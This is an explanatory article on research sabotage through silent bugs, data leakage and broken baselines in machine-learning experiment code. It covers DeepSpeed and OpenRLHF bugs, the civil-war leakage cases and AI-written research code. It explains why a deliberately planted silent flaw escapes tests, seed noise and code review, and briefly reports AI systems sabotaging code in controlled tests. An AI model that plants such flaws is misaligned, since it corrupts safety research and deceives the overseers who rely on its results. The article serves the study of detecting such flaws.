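# Hidden bugs in experiment code as a way to sabotage research

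## What experiment code does and why its errors can go unnoticed

Machine-learning researchers use experiment code to prepare data, train a model, evaluate it and compare the result with alternatives. They usually report the conclusion as a number or a difference between two numbers, such as one method beating another by two points or a model refusing dangerous requests 97% of the time. Many bugs stop the program, so whoever is running it finds out quickly, but others let it finish and output a wrong number.

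Sabotaging research through experiment code means deliberately introducing an error of the second kind. A person can do this, and so could an AI agent that writes code for a laboratory. This matters for AI safety because AI companies now let their models write much of their research code, including code for research on whether those same models are safe. Most of the evidence about such errors comes from honest mistakes, because programmers report those publicly.

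### One small experiment

Suppose a team has 10,000 film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and wants to know whether a new training method produces a better classifier than its current method. The current method is the baseline for the comparison.

A program first reads the reviews, cleans the text and turns it into numbers, working in small groups called batches. An error here changes what the model learns from. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a bug in Colossal-AI, a library for spreading the training of large models over many processors. The data loader failed to move on through the batches and kept loading identical prompts. With that bug, the film-review team's model would train on the same few dozen reviews many times and never see the thousands of others. It would still learn something,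 but its score would be low, and the team might well blame the method.

The code then splits the reviews into, say, 8,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test. If test reviews end up in the training portion, one form of data leakage, the score is too high.

During training, the program works through the batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one to reduce its mistakes. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and many teams lower it on a schedule as training goes on. In DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for large training runs, two update calls were in the wrong order, so the optimiser (the component that makes the adjustments) still used its default learning rate. If a team's new method were a learning-rate schedule, a bug could make the optimiser ignore it throughout training without crashing the program. Both arms of the experiment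 would then train at the same rate and score about the same, and the team would report that the schedule makes no difference when it had never tested it.

Two bugs in Keras, the high-level programming interface of the TensorFlow library, show what can go wrong between training and the final score. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who trained a toy model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it and got 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two classes. In the other bug, Keras computed the mean loss (a measure of error) for each batch and then gave every batch equal weight, even when the last batch had fewer examples. With three examples in batches of two and one, and mean losses of 10 and 9, it reported 9.5 instead of (2 × 10 + 9) / 3, or about 9.67. This bug affected only the reported loss, not the training, and the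 error was too small to draw attention.

Finally, the code subtracts the baseline's score from the new method's. A badly configured baseline makes almost any new method look good. An error in code that both methods share often shifts both scores by a similar amount and leaves the difference roughly unchanged, while an error that affects only one method directly biases the difference. The schedule example is an exception because the shared error removes the difference that the team set out to measure.

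### Why a wrong number raises no alarm

All of these are silent errors, which give a wrong result without a crash or an error message. A planted flaw is an error that somebody put into the code on purpose, so the same line of code can be an honest mistake or sabotage depending on what its author intended. A saboteur would have good reason to prefer a silent error, since a crash prompts someone to investigate.

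Programmers normally catch mistakes with tests, and a test needs a known right answer. To test a sorting routine, a programmer feeds in 3, 1, 2 and checks that the output is 1, 2, 3. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether the output is right. The film-review team has no oracle for its main result, because it is running the experiment to find out the score. A score of 12% would prompt the team to check the code. But if correct code would have given 88% and the flawed code gives 86%, both are plausible for a film-review classifier, so the score gives nobody a reason to suspect a bug.

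Silent bugs also occur in the libraries that experiment code runs on. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sort these bugs into nine types and find a fully general oracle, or test of correctness, for only one type, wrong gradients. (A gradient is the slope an optimiser uses to decide which way to adjust a model. A tester can check it by moving an input slightly and measuring how far the output moves.) Three more types have a partial oracle, which is to run the same calculation in two ways, for instance on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor, and compare the results. For the other five, someone has to work out the expected answer for each case. They estimate that covering all nine types in 100,000 test programs would take 900,000 oracles. Comparing two runs also produces false alarms, because programs that draw random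 numbers give different outputs each time anyway.

Zhang and colleagues then built TransFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to take the pattern of a bug from an old report, apply it to similar functions and write a test for each. It found 31 unreported silent bugs in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. Of these, 74% had been in the library for more than three years, and comparing results from the two kinds of processor would have missed 96%.

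A wrong answer can stay in a widely used library for three years. The script for a single experiment may have only two readers, including its author, and the team may never run it again after publishing the paper. The library figures therefore probably understate how long errors last in experiment code, though none of these studies measured that directly.

Tests can catch some of the errors above. For example, a team can check that the loader returns 8,000 different reviews, or that the learning rate at step 500 matches the schedule. But somebody has to think of each check beforehand, and each covers only part of the program, so none of them can show that the 86% is correct.

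### How common silent errors are

Tambon and colleagues made the first systematic count of silent bugs in a deep-learning framework. Three of them independently read each of 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras from TensorFlow's public issue tracker, looking for silent bugs that were real, reproducible and eventually fixed. They settled on 77, about 6.6% of the reports.

The 6.6% figure includes some bugs that could not have spoiled an experiment, but it leaves out a larger number that users never caught. Of the 77 silent bugs, 19.5% were wrong displayed messages, such as a progress bar that flooded the screen with equals signs. Wrong calculations were the largest category, at 29.9%, and wrong parameter settings made up 20.8%. In one of the parameter bugs, a user set the learning rate to zero, which should have frozen the model, but a parameter still fell from 0.90 to about 0.005. A bug was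 counted only if a user noticed it, reported it and persuaded the developers, and silent errors are the kind users tend to miss.

In a survey by the same authors, 72.8% of 103 TensorFlow users considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that crash or hang the program. The respondents were volunteers recruited through more than 4,000 email invitations and two Reddit forums, so people who had bad experiences with silent bugs may well be overrepresented. One respondent wrote of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". Most people take convergence, meaning that training settles down to a steady result, as the sign that their code works.

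The versions of Keras in that study are long out of date, and developers now train the largest models with specialised frameworks that split the work over hundreds of processors. Yu and colleagues studied 308 resolved bugs in three of these frameworks: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. "Incorrect functionality", where the program runs normally but produces the wrong output, was one of the three most common symptoms, along with crashes and failures to build the software.

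They also measured how much code it took to repair each bug. In 48% of cases, the developers changed ten lines or fewer. One repair consisted largely of correcting a buffer size from 12T to 12MB. A reviewer can easily miss a fault that small in a change of several hundred lines. The evidence shows that a small edit can be enough to do damage, but not that silent errors in particular tend to be small, because the 48% covers bugs of every kind, including crashes. Some silent bugs need large repairs. When DeepSpeed gave different answers to identical inputs with all random choices fixed, its developers had to change 1,155 lines. Tambon and colleagues likewise found that about half of the Keras fixes they could trace involved several kinds of change at once.

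More recent work examines bugs in PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, whose code most researchers never read. The compiler rewrites a model's code into a faster form before running it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, reviewed 296 reports from one year that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority. Silent errors, in which a compiled model gives wrong outputs, made up 19.2% of them, and compiler crashes made up 19.57%. Silent errors were therefore about as common as crashes among the high-priority reports, though not necessarily among all bugs.

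A quick check can miss a bug, as one of the 116 confirmed bugs that Li and colleagues collected shows. A small model holds a list of the numbers 2 to 7 and returns the next one each time a program calls it. After compilation, six calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated version of the calculation for the last two. Anyone who checked only the first four outputs would have found no error. In another case, the language model OLMo failed to converge in training because of a compiler bug. Five leading testing tools together detected 33.8% of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and none of those that arise when the compiler first records the structure of a model. Their own tool, AlignGuard, found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

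In such cases the experimenter's own script can be correct in every line and the result still wrong.

### How noise covers a flaw

Even a team that suspects an error may be unable to see its effect in the scores, because the same code gives slightly different scores with different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples.

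Take a case with round numbers. Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a flaw lowers the true average by 1 point. The team runs the sound version and the flawed version $n$ times each and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error from chance alone, is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 3$ this comes to about 0.82. The damage is 1 point and the measurement wobbles by 0.82, so three runs per arm say very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting the flaw with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the team needs

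$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm, where $\delta$ is the size of the effect. For $\delta = 1$ that gives about 16, or 32 runs in all. The table follows from the same arithmetic, on the assumption that scores have a normal distribution and that the team already knows the standard deviation.

| Runs per arm | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting the flaw | Chance that the flawed code scores higher |
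|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 11% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 35% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 61% | 1% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 81% | 0.2% |

With a single run of each version, the flawed code scores higher about one time in four. Real teams do somewhat worse than the table indicates, because they must estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. Smaller flaws take many more runs to detect, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of $\sigma/\delta$. A flaw that lowers the score by half a point needs about 63 runs per arm, which would take an afternoon for a small classifier but is infeasible for a large language model. BLOOM, a language model of 176 billion parameters that Yu and colleagues cite, took three and a half months and over a million processor-hours to train once.

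Using the same random seed for runs with and without a flaw sometimes removes random variation from the comparison. But a flaw often changes how many random numbers the program draws or in what order, and from then on the two runs differ as though they had different seeds.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the team has a correct copy of the code to compare with. Normally the team has only the version it is using. Running that version with more seeds makes the average more precise but can't reveal a constant error, because every run is wrong by the same amount on average.

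If noise of this size keeps three runs per arm from revealing a flaw that lowers the score by 1 point, it also keeps them from establishing a gain of 1 point. The danger is to teams that draw conclusions from such differences anyway, because a 1-point flaw in the new method's arm would cancel a real 1-point improvement and make the average difference zero.

### Who writes the code

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the faulty lines in experiment code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, process training data and automate evaluations and safety audits. These tasks cover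 most of the stages that the film-review team went through. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report on the same filing, mentions that advanced AI systems have sabotaged code in controlled tests.

There is some reason to doubt the 90% figure. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code is used without human changes. Anthropic also concedes that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics, and it has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells a coding product.

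Directing research is a larger role than writing code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the tasks with full autonomy. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models investigate how the work was done and assign the ratings. Because the company's own model rated its share of the work, the ratings are weak evidence for the exact percentage.

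Outside evidence supports the same conclusion, though. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

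The value of that control depends on how closely people can read the code the models write. Anthropic's engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing code than typing it. From July to September 2026, the daily volume of new code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

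## Data leakage: when test information reaches training

Data leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use goes into training a model or choosing among several models. It usually makes a score too high, and a team whose result is better than it hoped has little reason to look for a bug.

The film-review team's 1,000 test reviews stand in for reviews that nobody has written yet. The score is informative only if the test reviews are new to the model and resemble future ones. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. A model can exploit this relationship in the data set, but the relationship does not hold elsewhere.

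### The main types

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. In the simplest group, researchers fail to keep training and test data apart. They may have no separate test set, or their file may contain duplicates, so that the same film review ends up in both sets. Processing steps can also cause leakage. If few of the reviews are negative, the team may copy those to balance the two classes. If it does this before splitting the data, some test reviews will also appear in the training set. Filling in missing values and choosing features (input variables) also leak test information if the program uses the whole data set for these steps.

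Leakage can also come from features that the model could not have in real use. In one study that tried to predict hypertension, one of the features was whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. Doctors mostly prescribe those drugs after a diagnosis, so the model could use them to infer the diagnosis of past patients but could not do the same for a new patient.

In the remaining group, the test set does not represent the population of interest. A study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest, and so tested its model on an easier population than doctors see. In a study of tissue images, the training and test sets held different images of the same patients, although the claim was about new patients. Dates can cause the same problem, because a model that forecasts the future should not train on data from after its test period.

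Earlier work did not count an unrepresentative sample as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it has the same cause and effect as the other types, and this broader definition makes their totals somewhat larger.

### Duplicates in the test set

Suppose that 10% of the film-review team's test reviews also occur in the training data, and that the model has memorised them and always labels them correctly. On reviews it has never seen, it is right 70% of the time. Of the 1,000 test reviews, it gets all 100 duplicates right and 630 of the other 900, so the team measures an accuracy of 73%. In general, if $a$ is the true accuracy and $d$ is the share of duplicates,

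$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-d)\,a + d$$

and the inflation is $d(1-a)$, here 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 points. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would gain only half a point from the same duplicates, because it had fewer mistakes to hide.

The effect on a comparison depends on how much each method memorises the duplicates. Suppose the new method's true accuracy is 70% and the baseline's is 72%. If both memorise the duplicates, they score 73% and 74.8%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8 and the better method still wins. But one method may memorise far more than the other, for instance because it uses a larger model or trains for longer. If only the new method memorises the duplicates, it scores 73% and beats the baseline's 72%.

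Scoring the duplicates separately would immediately reveal the leak, because the model would score 100% on them and 70% on the rest. But someone would only run this check if they already suspected that there were duplicates.

### Choosing features too early

With a small data set, researchers often can't spare a separate test portion, so they use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. The result is the average of the ten scores.

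*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie and colleagues, uses a simulation to show how this can go wrong. *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of Stanford course notes based on that part of the book, simulates 200 people with 1,000 gene measurements each. Every measurement is random, and a coin toss decides who has cancer. The genes are therefore unrelated to cancer, and no method can get its error rate on new people below about 50%.

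The analyst in the example first picks the 20 genes most strongly associated with cancer across all 200 people, then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a classifier that uses those genes. According to the notes, the estimated error is 3%.

Among 1,000 random genes, some match the coin tosses fairly well by chance. The analyst chose the 20 that matched best using everyone's data, including data from the people who later serve as test cases, so the chance match appears in all ten parts of the data. The classifier learns the match from nine parts and finds it again in the tenth, but the match would not hold in new people.

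The 3% looks too low even for a flawed analysis of this size. The 20 best of 1,000 random genes would have chance correlations with the coin of only about 0.16 to 0.25, which by a rough calculation gives a cross-validated error near 20%. The figure in the notes may come from a version with fewer people and more genes. For example, the right and wrong ways to cross-validate are introduced in lecture slides from the University of Michigan with 5,000 predictors and 50 samples, where chance correlations would be much stronger. An estimate of 20% would still be badly wrong, since the true error is 50%.

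The analyst can correct this by moving the gene selection inside the loop. In each of the ten rounds, the program then picks 20 genes using only the nine training parts, fits the classifier and tests it on the part left out. According to Stanford University's notes, the error is then close to 50%. The correct and faulty programs contain the same operations in a different order.

Experts do not fully agree on which steps must wait until after the split. The textbook allows screening before the split if it ignores the outcome, for example by keeping the 1,000 genes that vary most from person to person. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes this. A reviewer who finds such a step before the split could therefore be looking at an error or at a practice from a leading textbook.

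### How many studies leakage has affected

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 papers from 17 fields that documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. These papers identified 329 affected studies in total, and all 20 found leakage. The peer-reviewed 2023 version lists 22 papers and 294 affected studies. A Princeton University web page of the same title, which they last updated in May 2024, lists 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

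The fall from 329 to 294 probably comes from stricter counting. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review, while the web page counts only 16 and 22 of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that report errors, so these totals don't measure how common leakage is. Their list leaves out any field where nobody had found errors, so "leakage in every field" means every field on the list. Rates vary widely between reviews. Pitfalls affected 18 of 122 papers in one review of neuroimaging and 156 of 171 in a review of research on predicting court decisions and other legal questions. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the papers' text and not their code.

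A journal's prestige gives little protection against data leakage. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2023 post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, mentions a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that had been cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

### The civil-war papers

Political scientists try to predict whether a country will have a civil war in a given period, using features such as national income, the poverty rate and whether the country is a democracy. They have traditionally used logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. From 2016 onwards, several papers reported much better predictions from more complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

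Of the 124 papers Kapoor and Narayanan collected, 12 focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on held-out data, and shared all their code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan read the code for these 12 and reran the analyses. Four contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed that complex models outperformed logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals for political science and international relations.

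Three of the four measured success by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Muchlinski and colleagues reported in 2016 that their random forest scored 0.94. Over 95% of the values in their test set were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test data together, and its inputs included whether a war had broken out.

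The program filled in missing values in each test case with numbers typical of training cases that had the same outcome, war or peace. The random forest then predicted the outcome from numbers derived from that outcome. For one variable, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, the values for war and peace overlapped a good deal in the original data but not at all among the filled-in values.

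The leak also biased the comparison toward random forests, which can learn that peace goes with one narrow range of values. Logistic regression can't learn this because it has a single weight for each variable.

Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with 2,000 artificial cases, half war and half peace, and a single variable whose average was one standard deviation higher for war. No classifier can get more than about 69% of such cases right on average. They deleted between 0% and 95% of the variable's values, filled them in with the faulty method and measured the accuracy of a random forest, which rose as they deleted more values.

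Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) inherited this mistake by reusing a data file in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) had a different problem, because several of their features encode the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress. They also used a country's current population and income, which a war can change. The study that first assembled the data had used earlier values of both for that reason.

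The table gives the scores of the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each paper, before and after correction. The scores are AUCs, except those for Kaufman and colleagues, which are accuracies. The complex model in that paper is AdaBoost.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
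| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Correcting the complex models removes most of their advantage. In Kaufman and colleagues' data, a rule that predicts the same outcome as the previous year gets 97.5% right, and none of the corrected models beats it.

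The reanalysis is good evidence that these four papers had not established their main claim. It is much weaker evidence that logistic regression is the better tool, because wars are rare and the scores are noisy. Muchlinski and colleagues' test set had 19 outbreaks of war in 896 rows. For another of the 12 papers, which had 11 outbreaks, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 around an AUC of 0.85.

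They also had to use a different program to fill the gaps in the test set of Muchlinski and colleagues, because the original one can't handle a variable with no values. Some of the fall from 0.94 to 0.64 may come from that change. But they kept the original program for the other two papers that had used filled-in data, and the advantage disappeared there too.

### Why reviewers miss it

Almost any study with incomplete data has to fill in missing values and split the data, and the mistake is in the order of these steps. A reviewer who reads the code line by line will find nothing wrong with either step, and the two may be hundreds of lines apart or in different files. The published text usually helps even less than the code. Muchlinski and colleagues did not report how much of their test set was missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that nobody could have caught any of the four errors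 by reading the papers.

Two critiques of the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues appeared in 2019, but neither critic noticed the leak. Muchlinski and colleagues replied with revised code that still contained it. Wang, who wrote one of the critiques, used the leaking data file in it.

Like any constant error, a leak also persists when the program is rerun. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the random forest from 2016, they got 0.95, close to the published 0.94. A rerun can show that researchers reported their output honestly, but not whether they interpreted it correctly.

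A leak can also be present in the data before an experiment begins. In the papers by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang, it was already in the data file before their own programs ran. Muchlinski and colleagues never released the code that produced the file, so nobody outside the team can tell why it also has "peace" in 777 rows where the original data do not record whether a war broke out. A reviewer who checks only an experiment's new code will miss these problems, and a single bad file can spoil every later study that uses it.

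To find an illegitimate feature, a reviewer needs to understand the subject as well as the code. They have to know what a column means and when its value became available. A reviewer who knows nothing about medicine could easily approve a column of drug names in a hypertension study.

Researchers' expectations make the problem worse. They hope their new method will beat the old one, and leakage gives them that result. For example, a laboratory might train a classifier to flag dangerous requests, then test it on requests that are mostly rewordings of the training examples. The high score would look like a reason to deploy the classifier, whether the overlap came from carelessness or sabotage.

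Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet", a set of 21 questions that make them argue that the test data are separate, that each feature is legitimate and that the test set represents the right population. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leak in all four civil-war papers, but they had already found the errors, which made this an easy trial. The sheet should help an honest team that has never thought about the order of its steps. It is much less useful against someone who planted the leak and can give false answers, and according to Princeton University's page, the sheets can't prevent false claims. A reader needs working code and data to check the answers.

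### Leakage in code written by AI

Language models make the same mistake as the people who wrote the code in all of these cases. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. Its developers observed that scripts written by language models can leak, for example by using test data to prepare the training data. They therefore added a checker that, before any program runs, extracts the code that prepares the data and passes it to a language model, which looks for leakage and rewrites the code if it finds any.

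The observation shows that AI-written code can contain leaks, but not how common they are or whether models produce them more often than human programmers do. The checker examines only the code that prepares the data, so it would probably also have passed the scripts of Colaresi and Mahmood and of Wang, because the leak was in the file they loaded.

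## Wrong baselines: when the comparison is broken

Because a claimed improvement is a difference between two scores, a bug on the baseline's side can create one by itself. Suppose the film-review team's new method really gets 88% and its baseline really gets 86%. A bug in the code that trains the baseline costs it 4 points, so the team measures 82% and reports a gain of 6 points instead of 2. The new method's code is correct in every line, and its 88% is correct too. In general,

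$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{baseline}}$$

where each $e$ is the error in that method's score. Whatever a bug takes away from the baseline, it adds to the measured gain. If the new method were truly worse than the baseline, at 84%, the same bug would still give it a 2-point win.

A broken baseline can be harder to notice than data leakage. Leakage can produce a score that a careful reader finds too good, but a broken baseline only gives an old method a mediocre score, which the team expected because it set out to improve on that method. Teams also have more reason to debug their own method than somebody else's, and some copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper without running the baseline themselves.

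### A baseline that several papers shared

Developers often teach a language model to solve math problems in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the ones that passed.

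Several research groups have proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which blend supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) or alternate between them. The groups reported that these methods beat the standard sequence of SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that the SFT baselines in this literature were too weak, and traced much of the problem to two bugs in software that the groups had used for the baselines. Three of the methods, LUFFY, ReLIFT and SRFT, had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences.

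### Gradients that never reached the optimiser

A batch of long solutions often doesn't fit into a graphics processor's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes the gradient for each, adds the gradients up and has the optimiser update the model once. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for a popular machine-learning library, illustrates this with four micro-batches of 8 examples, which should have the same effect as one batch of 32. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can also keep the optimiser in the computer's ordinary memory. The program then has to copy the gradients there from the graphics processor.

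The faulty version of DeepSpeed did this copying only after the first micro-batch. The GPU kept adding up the later gradients correctly but never passed them on. With four micro-batches per step, the optimiser would use only a quarter of the data. Over three passes through the data, each in a new random order, an example would have a $0.75^3$ chance of being left out every time, so about 42% of the worked solutions would never influence the model.

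The program kept running and the model kept learning. The optimiser was a version of Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller gradients alone hardly slow it down. The gradients and the loss looked wrong next to those from a correct run, but a team with only the faulty version would have had nothing to compare them with.

DeepSpeed's programmers introduced the bug in September 2024 while fixing another one. In the earlier bug, a counter started at the wrong value in the first step and the program copied gradients at the wrong times, according to *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, the note attached to the change. The change corrected the counter and rewrote the condition for copying. Somebody pointed out the new bug in a comment on the change, according to *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, but it stayed in the library until Limozin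 submitted a fix in 2026. His fix moves one function call so that it runs after every micro-batch.

DeepSpeed's developers fixed two related bugs at around the same time. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes one that dropped every gradient except the last in certain runs. Because of the other, fixed in *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, the program did not average the last micro-batch's gradient across processors. Users noticed that settings that should have been equivalent gave different results. In a ten-step test, two such settings had training losses of 6.896 and 6.999 before the second fix and 6.9057 and 6.9059 after it.

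### An average of averages

The other bug that Limozin and colleagues found was in OpenRLHF, a library for fine-tuning language models. The loss in SFT measures how badly the model predicts the tokens of the worked solutions, and it should be an average over all of them. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average is

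$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 90 \times 1.0}{100} = 1.1$$

OpenRLHF instead took the average for each micro-batch and then averaged the two results, which gives (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5.

Keras once had the same arithmetic error, but only in the loss it displayed. In OpenRLHF the optimiser used the wrong average, so the error changed what the model learned. Each of the 10 tokens in the short micro-batch has a weight of 0.5 / 10, or 0.05, and each of the 90 in the long one has a weight of 0.5 / 90, or about 0.0056. A token in the short micro-batch therefore counts nine times as much as a token in the long one, when all 100 should count equally. The same distortion arises when several processors each average their own share of a batch.

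Limozin and colleagues trace the error to code written for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, programmers pack texts into blocks of equal length, so averaging the averages gives the correct result. Worked solutions vary in length, so the same code gives the wrong average at almost every step.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, dates the discovery of this bug to 2021 and its rediscovery to October 2024. It also wrongly argues that the faulty calculation always gives a higher loss than the correct one. If the 10 tokens had a loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens a loss of 2.0, the faulty average would still be 1.5, below the correct 1.9.

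Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) reports the same fault in the company's training program, where splitting a batch changed the loss, which it should not have done. Hugging Face had a fix ready within a day. The developers of verl, another training framework, fixed theirs in November 2025. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, a similar library, still had the bug when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper.

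### How much the bugs lowered the baseline

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of the bugs by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They used the same data as the mixed-policy papers, about 46,000 problems with worked solutions. They fixed the bugs separately and together, and trained each version three times with different seeds. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and one test of general knowledge.

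| Version of SFT | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Only the averaging repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Only the optimiser bug repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, an independent framework | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimiser bug accounts for most of the lost points, and 5 points is far more than the variation between seeds. The evidence on the averaging bug is weaker. Repairing it adds 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other, and with three runs per version, either difference could be due to chance. However, Limozin and colleagues found that the repair made the training loss less erratic. The agreement between the repaired code and verl is a good sign that both are correct, because different programmers wrote them.

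The mixed-policy methods were built in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug could lower the baselines but not the new methods. On the six tests in the table, LUFFY's published scores average about 52.7, which is more than 4 points above the baseline with both bugs and more than 1 point below the repaired one. Fixing the bugs therefore changes which method scores higher on these tests.

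Limozin and colleagues then added the RL stage and compared the full sequence, SFT followed by RL, with five mixed-policy methods. It averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points more than SRFT, the best of the five. With a tenth of the usual RL steps, it still scored 55.6. The lead was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. On five benchmarks, SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, while HPT, the best mixed-policy method, averaged 21.5. Llama's original training included little mathematics, and Limozin and colleagues argue that the model could solve too few problems to learn much from RL until proper fine-tuning had taught it the basics.

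The size of these leads is less certain than their direction. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with a single seed each because of the cost, and took the other three methods' scores from the original papers. Their rerun of LUFFY on the Qwen model scored 46.3, well below the published 50.1, so it may not have reproduced the method faithfully. But 57.0 is higher than the published score too. The 22.2-point lead is less certain, because HPT's developers had used a simpler prompt for Llama.

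Even after the correction, SRFT scored 62.5 on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 59.9 for the standard sequence of SFT followed by RL. SRFT and HPT also remain slightly ahead of corrected SFT alone on the mathematics benchmarks. The experiments cover only mathematical training and two fairly small models. ReLIFT's exact SFT configuration is not public, and HPT does not describe its own in detail, so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that the same bugs affected those baselines. They also did not test whether mixed-policy training would help a model that had already gone through proper SFT. Their result undermines the published comparisons, but mixed-policy training could still have some value.

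### Baselines with poor settings

SRFT's baseline was also weak, but because of its training settings. Fu and colleagues, who developed SRFT, chose a learning rate ten times lower than the one in the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers, and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues trained the baseline in verl with these settings, its average score fell from 53.8 to 48.3. The baseline gets the same score with both bugs, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the code or the settings were at fault.

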